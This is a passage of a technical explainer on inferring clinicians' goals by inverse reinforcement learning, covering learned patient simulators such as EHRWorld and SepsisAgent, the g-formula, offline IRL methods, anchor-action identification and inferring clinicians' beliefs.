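Steps 3 and 4 produce a rollout. Many rollouts from the same starting point show the range of possible futures, and an IRL algorithm can average over them instead of summing over a table of transition probabilities. The network generalises from similar patients, so it gives a prediction even for combinations of patient and treatment that aren't in the records.

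Rollouts also take little compute. In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) ran 622,592 week-long simulations of hospital patients in about nine hours on four graphics processors. At that speed, the 210,000 trial runs in the earlier apprenticeship learning example would take about three hours.

### How errors accumulate

In a rollout, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, so errors carry over. Suppose a simulator overestimates blood pressure by 1 mmHg at every four-hour step, and a fraction $\rho$ of any existing error survives to the next step. After $n$ steps the total error is

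$$1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \cdots + \rho^{\,n-1}$$

After two days, or 12 steps, the error is 7.2 mmHg if $\rho$ is 0.9, as when the body tends to restore its usual pressure. It is 12 mmHg if $\rho$ is 1, and 21.4 mmHg if $\rho$ is 1.1, as might happen in an unstable patient in whom small differences grow. The treatment policy can add to the problem. If the simulated pressure drifts upwards, the policy will cut the vasopressor dose too early, and the rollout may reach situations that are rare in the records.

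Mu, Huang and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy in *EHRWorld* (2026). In February 2026 they released three simulators, which are language models trained on hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, the newer version of the Boston records. Their dataset has 110,513 stays, which lasted about five days on average and contained 17.5 million events in total. At each time point, the simulator receives the doctors' orders and predicts a result for each test. Drugs and procedures have no result, but they enter the history and can influence later predictions.

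The team kept 579 of these stays out of training and tested the simulators on them, first with the true history at every step and then with the simulator's own earlier predictions instead. The table compares the largest simulator with two general-purpose language models. F1 measures accuracy on categories, and a perfect score is 1.

| Measure | Model | True history | Own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
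| Numerical results within 25% of the true value | EHRWorld-14B | 80.6% | 71.6% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 78.9% | 67.4% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.0% | 64.9% |
| Normal or abnormal (F1) | EHRWorld-14B | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Results in words, such as bacterial cultures (F1) | EHRWorld-14B | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

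Averaged across the three measures over whole stays, EHRWorld-14B scored 0.765 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.618. About four fifths of that gap comes from results reported in words, where EHRWorld was already far ahead at a single step. The general models were not trained on these records, so part of their disadvantage may be unfamiliarity with the hospital's wording. EHRWorld leads by about four percentage points on numerical results, where any prediction within 25% of the true value counts as correct. That margin is so generous that if a patient's blood sodium is 140, predictions of 105 and 175 both count as correct, although either level would be life-threatening.

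The test also gives the simulator hints about how each stay turned out. Its input includes the diagnoses from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of a stay, and the tests that doctors ordered. Doctors order tests when they suspect a change. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the mere presence of an order was associated with survival for 86% of 272 common laboratory tests. If an analyst changes the treatment on the first day, the later orders in the record still reflect what happened to the real patient. Mu and colleagues leave the comparison of alternative treatments to future work.

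### A language model that tries treatments first

The sepsis system in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, May 2026) does compare alternatives. Wu, Yan and colleagues extracted 20,092 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, covering 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. Like the AI Clinician, their system uses four-hour steps and 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. Its world model is a small neural network that predicts 42 variables one step ahead. The model also uses a 48-hour window to predict death within 90 days, with a C-statistic of 0.80.

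At each step, a language model proposes a few doses, reads the simulated responses and then prescribes. Access to the simulator did not reliably help existing language models. For Gemini-3-Flash, it lowered one estimate of the policy's value from 8.17 to 4.05 and raised another from 9.09 to 10.01. Language models often overtreated patients to raise their blood pressure quickly. In 241 stays that four emergency medicine specialists and trainees helped to check, three language models with the simulator overdosed patients in 7% to 10% of cases.

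Wu and colleagues therefore trained a smaller language model, SepsisAgent, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning inside the simulator. In the 241 stays, it overdosed patients in 0.8% of cases. The researchers also estimated its value on 725 real stays by giving more weight to patients whose treatment matched its choices. The reward was 15 for survival and −15 for death, with smaller amounts for changes in organ function and blood lactate.

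| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted by whole stay | Weighted step by step | Followed guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 | 94.8% |
| AI Clinician | 5.98 | 9.94 | 9.88 | 87.2% |
| WD3QNE, an earlier reinforcement learning method | 8.72 | 12.07 | 23.20 | 87.6% |
| o3 with simulator and guidelines | 9.46 | 10.27 | 22.95 | 96.9% |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 | 98.0% |

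SepsisAgent scores well on all three estimates, but the estimates are hard to trust. Two of them differ by a factor of two when applied to the clinicians' own treatment, for which the outcomes are known, and all three depend on the same confounded records. Training penalised guideline violations, so the guideline score is not independent evidence either.

The simulator's predictions can be rough. In one published example, it predicted that a 76-year-old man would produce 56 ml of urine over the next four hours with a low dose of fluid, 1,719 ml with a medium dose and 679 ml with a very high dose. These differences are probably random variation between single draws, since no plausible effect of fluid follows that pattern. At a later step, it predicted an impossible liver enzyme level of −10.7. Averaging over many rollouts would remove most of the random variation, but not any error in the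 simulator's average prediction.

### What the COVID-19 test checked

Akagi and colleagues trained a network to continue a patient's timeline, one entry at a time. They had records of 373,890 patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital and used about 341,000 of them for training, with more than 400 million entries. An entry can be a diagnosis, a test result, a prescription or a discharge, so the network predicts the doctors' decisions along with the patient's condition.

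They trained it on data up to the end of 2022 and then simulated 195 COVID-19 admissions from 2023, with 256 rollouts of seven days for each version of a patient. In some versions they made the patient 5 to 15 years older. In others they raised C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, or creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. They had listed in advance how three outcomes should change:

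| Change to the record | Deaths | Use of remdesivir, an antiviral drug | Stays over 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older age | Rose, as expected | No consistent change; expected a rise | No consistent change; expected a rise |
| Higher C-reactive protein | Rose, as expected | Rose, as expected | Rose, as expected |
| Higher creatinine | Rose, as expected | Fell, as expected | Rose, but possibly by chance |

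The network had evidently learned which patients tend to die and which patients doctors tend to treat. Both are useful in a simulator, but none of the changes to the records was a treatment. Raising C-reactive protein makes the record describe a sicker patient, and the rise in remdesivir use is a prediction of what doctors would do. IRL already has the doctors' decisions and needs a model of how those decisions affect patients.

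A more relevant test would add a remdesivir prescription to some timelines, remove it from others and compare the change in predicted deaths with the effect found in a randomised trial. If doctors gave remdesivir mainly to sicker patients, confounding could lead the network to predict more deaths with the drug. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that conditioning on an observed treatment differs from simulating an intervention.

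### When a rollout estimates a treatment effect

A method from causal inference, the g-formula of James Robins, specifies when the two coincide. Suppose doctors give a drug to a random half of 200 similar patients on day 1. On day 2, blood pressure is stable in 70% of the treated patients and 40% of the others. Doctors now give the drug to 80% of unstable patients and 20% of stable ones. Survival depends on the patient's pressure and treatment on day 2:

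| Blood pressure on day 2 | Survival with the drug on day 2 | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 95% | 90% |
| Unstable | 70% | 60% |

Of the 38 patients who receive the drug on both days, 79% survive, compared with 82% of the 44 who never receive it. The drug looks slightly harmful because most patients who receive it twice are still unstable on day 2.

The g-formula instead asks what would happen if everyone received the same treatment. It first predicts day-2 pressure from the day-1 treatment, then predicts survival from that pressure and the day-2 treatment:

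$$\text{always treat: } 0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.70 = 87.5\%$$

$$\text{never treat: } 0.4 \times 0.90 + 0.6 \times 0.60 = 72\%$$

The drug therefore saves about 15 more patients in every 100. For any number of steps, the expected outcome under a sequence of treatments $\bar a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y^{\bar a}\big] = \sum_{l_0, \dots, l_K} \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid \bar l_K, \bar a_K\big] \prod_{k=0}^{K} p\big(l_k \mid \bar l_{k-1}, \bar a_{k-1}\big)$$

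where $l_k$ stands for the measurements at step $k$ and a bar means the history up to that step. As Fan and colleagues explain, a rollout approximates this sum by random sampling. It draws each set of measurements in turn, while the analyst fixes the treatments.

The approximation is valid under the same three assumptions that counterfactual IRL needs (consistency, overlap and no hidden confounders), and they must hold at every step of the rollout.

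Consistency can fail if doctors couldn't give the treatment in the form simulated. Fan and colleagues describe an audit of intensive care records in which some components of treatment never occurred separately. Changing one ventilator setting altered a simulator's prediction less than replacing the whole configuration with a comparable patient's.

The correction in the invented example would fail if the confounder were hidden. Without the day-2 blood pressures, a simulator could at best predict 79% and 82%, however many records it had. Those predictions would be exactly right for patients under usual care.

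The network's predictions must also be accurate in every situation that the rollouts reach. Fan and colleagues also discuss an extreme failure in a simulator of an advertising campaign for a health product. When its developers switched off all future advertising in the simulator, the predicted share of patients taking up the product rose from 31% to 89%. The developers attributed this to differences between people who had and hadn't seen the advertisements.

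CaMeWM, a simulator for planning liver cancer treatment, respects the overlap condition by limiting its options to treatments that comparable patients received. This restriction is sensible for planning, but in IRL it would exclude many of the options that doctors rejected, and the algorithm needs predictions for those options to explain why doctors rejected them.

### Clinical validation

In a July 2026 review, Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. More than half were available as preprints. Most work in the field used past records, covered a single task or had not reached patients. Liu and colleagues likewise write that simulators that continually update a patient's state and plan treatment are a goal rather than a clinical reality. The closest examples guide ultrasound probes and instruments, whose effects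 appear within seconds.

Fan and colleagues say that before anyone uses a simulator to judge which treatment is better for a patient, its developers should define the effect in advance, check that similar patients received each treatment, test how much hidden confounding would change the answer, and compare the results with randomised trials. HealthFormer, a model of physiological measurements, provides an early example of the last step. Its developers used it to predict individual changes over six months in a nutrition trial excluded from its training data.

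A model can forecast accurately and still get treatment effects wrong. A study reported by Fan and colleagues tested whether changing an action moved a forecast in the direction known to be correct. On four of the five datasets where this could be tested, the most accurate forecasting models did no better than chance. Adding a training objective that rewarded the correct direction improved results on this test without changing forecast accuracy. PHYSIO WORLD, an intensive care simulator, includes 70 rules about the direction of 28 drugs' effects. The rules reduced errors on unfamiliar data, and reversing them increased errors. Such rules would prevent the mistake about insulin and glucose described earlier, but they don't specify the size of an effect.

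### Using a simulator for IRL

A patient simulator meets some of the conditions that make games suitable for IRL. The analyst can return a virtual patient to any earlier state, and a bad choice harms nobody. The simulator is also a fixed program, but its rules are estimates of how patients respond, whereas a game's program determines what happens in the game. The records still omit things the doctor saw. Even a perfect simulator would describe the real dynamics, which may differ from what the doctor expected.

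Rare treatments remain the main weakness of learned simulators. Suppose doctors give a high dose to 1% of patients, and the simulator overstates survival on that dose by 40 percentage points. Averaged over all patients, the error is only 0.4 percentage points, which a test on held-out records could easily miss. But if doctors value survival at 10 units of reward, the same error changes the inferred burden of the high dose by 4 units. The simulator's uncertainty estimates may not reveal the problem. In one study that Fan and colleagues cite, hiding half of the measurements sharply increased forecast errors while the model's estimated uncertainty fell.

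IRL can make such errors more damaging because many of its algorithms search for the best policy under each candidate reward. Fan and colleagues note that such a search tends to find the places where a learned model's predictions are too optimistic. The algorithm would then compare the doctors with a policy that succeeds only in the simulator, and adjust the reward to explain why they didn't follow it.

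A simulator is more promising where doctors give different treatments to similar patients, the response appears within hours, and trials confirm the size of the effect. Blood pressure after a change in vasopressor dose may nearly meet these conditions. A simulator could predict it better than a table of transition counts by using the patient's full history. For survival after an unusual dose, where the table has no data, the simulator mainly supplies a guess that looks more certain than it is.

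Bica and colleagues' counterfactual IRL applied a version of this idea to real clinicians in 2020, but used average predictions instead of sampled futures. None of the newer systems in Fan and colleagues' comparison tables infers a reward from clinicians' decisions. SepsisAgent uses a reward that its developers wrote.

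## Can a reward be inferred without a dynamics model?

An analyst can infer a reward without writing down transition probabilities, but still needs evidence of what different actions lead to. "Model-free" methods usually get this evidence from new trials or from the next states in past records. Methods that use neither can predict what doctors will do but can't show what the doctors are trying to achieve.

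### What "model-free" can mean

Researchers use the term for methods with quite different requirements:

| What the method needs | Examples | Use with patients |
|---|---|---|
| New trials, or records of a different policy | Relative entropy IRL, guided cost learning, adversarial IRL | In a simulator, or with records from doctors who have different habits |
| Recorded transitions (a state, an action and the next state) | Least-squares temporal differences, deep successor features, inverse soft-Q learning | Yes, for treatments that doctors give often |
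| Mainly states and actions | Behaviour cloning, energy-based distribution matching | Yes, to predict choices |

Relative entropy IRL, from 2011, works with trajectories recorded under a policy other than the expert's. It gives more weight to the trajectories that a candidate reward favours, then compares their weighted average features with the expert's. The transition probabilities cancel out of the weights, so the analyst only needs to know how likely each recorded action was under the recording policy. But each trajectory's weight is the product of the corrections at every step. If each correction is a factor of two, a patient with 12 steps counts as 4,096 patients. Guided cost learning, from 2016, reduces this problem by collecting new trajectories under a policy that it keeps improving.

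Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the current policy's. If $D$ is the classifier's probability that a step came from the expert, the reward for that step is $\log D - \log(1-D)$. For example, if the expert takes an action in some state twice as often as the policy does, the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The algorithm trains the policy on this reward, runs the policy to produce new behaviour and retrains the classifier.

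*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) points out that adversarial IRL can't work without running its candidate policies. That rules out using it on real patients. A learned simulator could replace the patients, but its errors would then affect the inferred reward.

### Using recorded next states

Lee and colleagues adapted apprenticeship learning to the offline setting. The original algorithm needs the dynamics to predict a policy's feature expectations, or discounted feature totals. Lee and colleagues estimate these totals by temporal-difference learning. They train a neural network $\mu(s,a)$ to predict the totals that follow action $a$ in state $s$ if policy $\pi$ makes all later choices. For each recorded transition, they move the prediction towards the target

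$$\phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \mu(s',a')$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the features collected now and $s'$ is the next state in the chart. There are no transition probabilities in the formula.

The two-state intensive care example shows why this works. The features are "stable this hour" and "dose given", and a stable patient's totals are (10, 0). Suppose the records contain ten treated unstable patients, seven of whom became stable within the hour. To evaluate the policy of always treating, we start with a guess of (0, 0) for unstable patients and repeatedly average the targets over the ten records. The estimate becomes (6.3, 1), then (8.0, 1.27), then (8.46, 1.34), and settles at (8.63, 1.37). These totals match those computed earlier from the known probability of 0.7 because the recovery rate in the records is also 0.7.

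The method therefore needs good coverage as much as a table of counts does. Suppose the records include only five untreated patients, three of whom became stable, which gives an estimate of 0.6. If the true chance of becoming stable without treatment is 0.4, at least three of five patients will do so about a third of the time. For a doctor who always treats, using 0.6 instead of 0.4 lowers the upper limit on the burden of a dose from 0.59 to 0.14, as in the first example. With no untreated patients at all, the network would still return a number, extrapolated from the treated ones.

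The full method is a loop:

1. Train a network on the records to predict both the doctor's action and the patient's next state. Use its inner layers as the features and its predicted actions as the starting policy.
2. Estimate the current policy's feature totals by temporal differences.
3. Find reward weights under which the doctors' totals beat those of every policy tried so far.
4. Find the best policy for that reward, using the same records, and go back to step 2.

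The loop stops when the policy's totals are close to the doctors' totals, or when its predictions of the doctors' actions stop changing much. It usually took fewer than five rounds.

Two older methods also estimate feature totals from recorded transitions. In 2011, Klein and colleagues used least-squares temporal differences (LSTD), which fits a linear function instead of a neural network. Their later method, structured classification IRL (SCIRL), gives each action the score $w \cdot \mu(s,a)$ and sets the weights $w$ so that the doctor's choice scores highest. This avoids searching for a new policy in every round, but it still requires the feature totals $\mu$.

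Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), from 2021, first learns the long-run values $Q(s,a)$ and then calculates the reward as $Q(s,a)$ minus the discounted value of the next state. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) explains that this takes much less computation than computing values from a reward, which requires planning. But a patient's chart shows only one next state for each dose. If a stable patient has a value of 10 and an unstable one 8, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the calculation subtracts 9 for a patient who recovered and 7.2 for one who didn't. The same dose then gets two rewards 1.8 apart. Averaging over many patients removes this noise, but rare treatments have few patients to average over.

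### Why the loop has to start near the doctors' policy

Many IRL algorithms begin with a random policy. In the offline setting, a random policy would choose doses that doctors rarely gave, so the network would have to estimate their feature totals from little data. The errors would affect the reward weights and then the next policy, and no new trial could correct them. Starting close to the doctors' policy keeps the estimates where the records have enough data.

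Lee and colleagues found that their method didn't converge on sepsis data without such a start. They used records of 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, with 46 variables and five levels of vasopressor dose. They then measured how often each method's preferred dose matched the doctors' in held-out records:

| Method | Matched the doctors' dose |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 80% |
| Deep successor features | 79% |
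| LSTD | 39% |
| SCIRL | 36% |
| Random choice | 20% |

All three IRL methods started from the same policy, and LSTD and SCIRL lost about half of that policy's accuracy. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to records that covered only a narrow range of states and actions.

They argue that the 79% match means their method found a reward that leads to the doctors' behaviour. But the features came from a network trained to predict the doctors' actions, so a weighted sum of them can reproduce those predictions without representing a goal. It would also help to know how often never giving a vasopressor would match the doctors' choices, since many sepsis patients don't need one.

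The learned reward favoured a high vasopressor dose over none when a patient had low blood pressure, a fast heart rate or a low platelet count. Clinical experts found this sensible, but vasopressors don't raise platelet counts. Like the weight on temperature in counterfactual IRL, the platelet part of the reward probably reflects what prompts treatment rather than what the treatment is meant to achieve.

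### Inferring a range of rewards

Since many rewards fit the same behaviour, it can be more informative to estimate how plausible each one is. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this offline with approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL). One neural network gives a mean and a variance for the reward, which define a probability distribution $q$, and another gives the long-run values $Q$. The algorithm trains both to maximise a sum over the recorded steps:

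$$\sum \Big[ \log \pi_Q(a \mid s) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big) \;+\; \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big) \Big]$$

The log-probability of the doctor's action, $\log \pi_Q(a \mid s)$, is higher when the values predict that action well. The KL term measures how far the reward distribution is from the starting assumption $p$, a bell curve centred on zero. The last term links the two networks. $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$ is the reward that the values imply for one recorded step, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the reward distribution has to match it. The next state $s'$ and next treatment $a'$ come from the chart. Without the last two terms, the method would be behaviour cloning, which only predicts actions from states.

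Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on MIMIC-III records divided into one-day steps. One task was to predict whether doctors would ventilate a patient, and the other was to predict decisions about both ventilation and antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and precision in both. For ventilation, however, all seven methods, including behaviour cloning, had C-statistics between 0.904 and 0.920. Predictive performance therefore barely distinguishes methods that infer a reward from those that don't.

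The inferred reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below the intensive care average. This could mean that doctors expect a ventilator to raise oxygen levels, which is a belief about dynamics. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that a reward for state-action pairs inevitably includes some information about dynamics. They also fitted a reward that depends only on the patient's state, in which blood pressure had the largest weight. This reward is closer to a goal, but it leaves out any burden of ventilation itself.

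The true reward behind the hospital records is unknown, so Bajgar and colleagues tested AVRIL on 100 random gridworlds where they knew the reward. With the $\lambda$ that had worked best on other gridworlds, AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states, when they should have contained it in about 90%. A slow sampling method achieved 89%. If $\lambda$ was too low, AVRIL returned its starting assumption about the reward, and if it was too high, AVRIL's distribution over rewards shrank almost to a single reward. A policy planned with AVRIL's average reward scored −22, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the best policy 100.

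Bajgar and colleagues' own method, QVIRL, also models uncertainty about long-run values. Its intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, and its policy scored 71, but the gridworlds had known dynamics. In larger problems, QVIRL relies on sampled next states, and Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding data from outside the expert's demonstrations, because uncertainty matters most in states the expert never visits. For patients, such data would have to come from doctors with different habits.

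### Learning from states and actions alone

Energy-based distribution matching (EDM) adds a term to behaviour cloning that is meant to keep the states the learned policy would visit similar to those in the records. EDM calculates this term from the policy network's outputs, so it doesn't need next states. For the same reason, it provides no evidence of how a different dose would change a patient's state.

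Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, develops a series of methods based on EDM and tests them on students and hospital patients. EM-EDM sorts the records into groups with separate rewards, and THEMES lets the reward change during a patient's stay. The newest, CCHAL, gives more weight to decisions where successful and unsuccessful cases differ. The hospital tests used 3,726 stays from Christiana Care, 5,110 from the Mayo Clinic and 8,188 from MIMIC-III, half of them with septic shock. The table shows how well each method predicted clinicians' treatment decisions, measured by F1:

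| Method | Christiana Care | Mayo Clinic | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.499 | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| EDM | 0.631 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| EM-EDM | 0.607 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| THEMES | 0.668 | 0.838 | 0.936 |
| CCHAL | 0.675 | 0.861 | 0.935 |

The newer methods clearly predict better than EDM, but their advantage over behaviour cloning may be exaggerated. Behaviour cloning's C-statistic was about 0.50 in all three datasets, no better than chance, although it did well in Chan and van der Schaar's ventilation test. The tasks differ, but such a large difference in performance suggests that Islam's implementation of behaviour cloning was a weak baseline.

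It is also unclear whether the clinicians' goals changed during a stay. A doctor who gives a drug on the first day and stops it on the third may have the same goal throughout, but expect less benefit from the drug by the third day. A method without a model of the patient's response can mistake this lower expected benefit for a change in goals.

The earlier methods in the series obtain an explicit reward by grouping patients' states into clusters and fitting the reward in a small MDP of those clusters, which again requires a model of the transitions. CCHAL instead fits a reward to rank stays without shock above stays with shock. Such a reward describes which patterns of care were associated with good outcomes, but not what the doctors wanted, because the doctors whose patients went into shock presumably wanted to prevent it too.

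In a case study, CCHAL recommended the first treatment 65 minutes after the patient arrived, seven hours before the clinicians gave one. Islam presents this as an example of earlier intervention, but it is a wrong prediction by the standard used in the table. Nobody knows whether earlier treatment would have helped the patient.

Islam could test a policy directly in a classroom, where a poor choice does little harm. In a trial with 104 students, tutoring software let students choose how to work on each problem but sometimes overrode their choices. A version using an EDM policy, trained on data from 244 earlier students, led to higher test scores than an expert-designed baseline. It also beat a reinforcement learning policy trained on data from 2,716 students, after adjustment for earlier scores. The trial is good evidence that the policy was useful, but it didn't test an inferred reward.

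### A reward that fits any dynamics

States and actions alone do provide one reward that reproduces the doctors' behaviour perfectly. As van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show, it is the logarithm of the policy:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

For a doctor who treats 73% of unstable patients, the reward is −0.31 for treating and −1.31 for waiting. Under this reward, every state has a soft value of zero, so the next state makes no difference and the same policy is soft-optimal under any transition table. The reward explains doctors' choices only as a preference for what they usually do. A method judged only on its predictions could learn a similar reward.

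The log-policy is still useful for comparing policies. Under the same dynamics, every reward that fits the doctors' behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies. For the two-state patient, the value of always treating is 2.4 higher than that of always waiting, however much a stable hour is worth to the doctor. A hospital could therefore measure how much worse one policy is than another by its doctors' standards without identifying their reward, but it would need the transition probabilities. If untreated patients recovered with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the difference would be 1.6.

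### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists who use dynamic discrete choice models have a standard way to single out one reward. They choose an anchor action $a_0$ and assume that its reward is known in every state. The identity linking reward, policy and dynamics then becomes an equation for the unknown values $V$:

$$V(s) = r(s,a_0) - \log \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_0)\, V(s')$$

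Each state has one such equation, and together they determine every $V(s)$ using only the anchor's transition probabilities. The identity then gives the reward of any other action, but this requires that action's transition probabilities too. Deep PQR, from 2020, carries out these steps with flexible machine learning models. Van der Laan and colleagues also let the analyst fix the average reward of several actions in each state instead of the reward of one.

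The result depends heavily on the anchor's assumed reward. Take the doctor who treats 73% of unstable patients, and let waiting be the anchor. Its reward is zero in an unstable hour, and the analyst has to choose its reward in a stable hour:

| Assumed reward of a stable hour | Inferred reward of giving a dose |
|---|---|
| 0 | +1.8 |
| 1 | +1.2 |
| 5 | −1.2 |

Setting the anchor's reward to zero everywhere is simple, but here it makes a stable hour worth no more than an unstable one. The dose becomes a burden only when a stable hour is worth more than about 3.

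Van der Laan and colleagues first released their work in December 2025. Their main contribution is a way to calculate valid confidence intervals for such results when flexible machine learning models estimate the policy and the transitions. Errors in those models would ordinarily bias the result. The correction removes the leading part of this bias, so with enough data, the margin of error roughly halves when the number of patients quadruples.

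The theory requires every action to have some minimum probability in every state, a condition that fails if doctors never give certain doses. It also assumes the discount factor is known. The intervals account for sampling error, but not for a wrong anchor, hidden confounders or doctors' mistaken beliefs about a treatment.

### What could serve as an anchor in medicine?

Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that an outside option might reasonably have an immediate reward of zero, which is plausible for a shopper who buys nothing. But a doctor who does nothing may leave a patient in pain or danger, so the reward for doing nothing has to vary with the patient's condition.

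The anchor must also be an action that doctors choose reasonably often in every state. The equation for $V$ contains the logarithm of the anchor's probability, and when that probability is small, a small error in estimating it changes the logarithm a lot. In intensive care, doctors rarely withhold vasopressors from patients in severe shock, so withholding them is a poor anchor. If the analyst estimates that doctors withhold the drug from 0.1% of these patients when the true figure is 1%, the logarithm is wrong by 2.3. Doctors keep the current dose more often, but the reward for doing so includes the unknown burden of that dose.

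Postponing an operation is a better candidate. Surgeons often decide to wait when a patient has occasional gallbladder pain, and trials can show what happens to similar patients who wait. The analyst could take the reward for waiting from surveys in which people rate how bad it is to live with such pain. The inferred reward for surgery would then correctly include a fee for operating or a dislike of the procedure. But if surgeons consider the pain less serious than the survey respondents do, the analyst will mistake that difference for a dislike of operating.

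## Can a clinician's own beliefs about treatment effects be inferred from decisions?

An analyst can infer what a clinician believes about a treatment's effects if the clinician's goals are known. Decisions alone don't reveal both beliefs and goals, because a doctor who expects a large benefit from a drug may prescribe it as often as one who gives little weight to its side effects.

Beliefs are still worth inferring because clinicians often misjudge the benefits of treatment. When they do, an analyst who assumes their expectations are correct will misread their motives.

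### Three doctors with the same charts

Suppose trials show that a drug adds 10, 20 and 30 percentage points to the chance of recovery in three groups of patients. A soft-optimal doctor treats 50%, 73% and 88% of them, so the log-odds of treating are about 0, 1 and 2. If the doctor's expectations are correct, recovery must be worth 10 to the doctor and the drug must carry a burden of 1. But two other doctors would leave the same charts:

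| Value of recovery | Burden of the drug | Benefit the doctor expects in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10, 20 and 30 points |
| 5 | 1 | 20, 40 and 60 points |
| 10 | 2 | 20, 30 and 40 points |

The second doctor cares half as much about recovery but expects twice the benefit. The third minds the drug twice as much but overestimates its benefit by 10 points. Adding more groups of patients won't distinguish these doctors if each keeps making the same kind of error.

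Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed more generally that behaviour alone can't separate people's preferences from their departures from rationality, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Unknown beliefs also add to the ambiguity from potential shaping, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar.

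One response is to assume that beliefs are probably close to the truth. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) fits the reward and the believed dynamics $\hat P$ together, by maximising an objective that is essentially

$$\sum \log \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \lambda \sum \log \hat P(s' \mid s,a)$$

The first sum is higher when the model predicts the doctor's choices well, and the second is higher when the doctor's beliefs match what happened to the patients. The analyst sets $\lambda$ according to how accurate the doctor's beliefs are likely to be. In the example, all three doctors fit the choices perfectly, so only the second sum can separate them. If the records reflect the drug's real effects, the first doctor scores highest for any positive $\lambda$. The analyst would then report that the doctor has accurate beliefs, but only because the second sum builds in the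 assumption that accurate beliefs are more likely.

### Learning beliefs from known goals

Better evidence comes from watching people pursue goals that the analyst already knows. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for this:

1. Record a person's actions on several tasks with known rewards $R_1, R_2, \dots$
2. Find one set of believed transition probabilities $T$ under which the person's actions on all of these tasks are close to soft-optimal.
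3. Record the person on a task with an unknown reward, and run ordinary IRL using the fitted beliefs to model the person's planning.

Step 2 minimises

$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \Big( Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big] \Big)^2$$

The first term measures how badly the values $Q_i$ predict the person's actions on task $i$. The second, weighted by $\rho$, penalizes values that don't follow from the known reward and the believed dynamics. The formula leaves out the next states that occurred, because they aren't evidence of what the person expected.

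Observing a single task isn't enough to infer what someone believes their actions do. If a player only ever heads for one target, their actions fit a belief that those actions lead straight to it. That belief can't explain how the player uses the same buttons to reach other targets. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting beliefs to next states that some real action could produce. This helped when a simulated player confused the buttons in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from place to place.

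Reddy and colleagues tested their method on a seven-by-seven grid, with each of the 49 cells serving as the target in one task. A simulated player confused the four direction buttons, so it might press "left" and move down. Standard IRL, which assumed that the player knew the real controls, failed to learn the right reward. The same algorithm learned accurate rewards when it used the fitted beliefs. A variant of SERD, which had to learn the reward and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method. This comparison mainly shows how much the known-reward tasks help. The simulated player also planned almost perfectly from its mistaken beliefs, as the method assumes.

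### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues then studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a task with known rewards. The players crashed often, and the beliefs that best explained their actions were that the game ran more slowly and had weaker forces than it really did. This agrees with the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity.

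A player's true beliefs can't be observed directly, so the researchers tested the fitted beliefs by using them to assist the player. Their software inferred where the player expected the craft to go next, then took the action that would actually move it there. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

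The improvement shows that the fitted model was useful, but it is weaker evidence that the model describes what players believed. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would make landing easier for almost anyone. A player with slow reactions could look as if they expected a slow game. Reddy and colleagues mention that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simpler version because the full one is too hard to think through.

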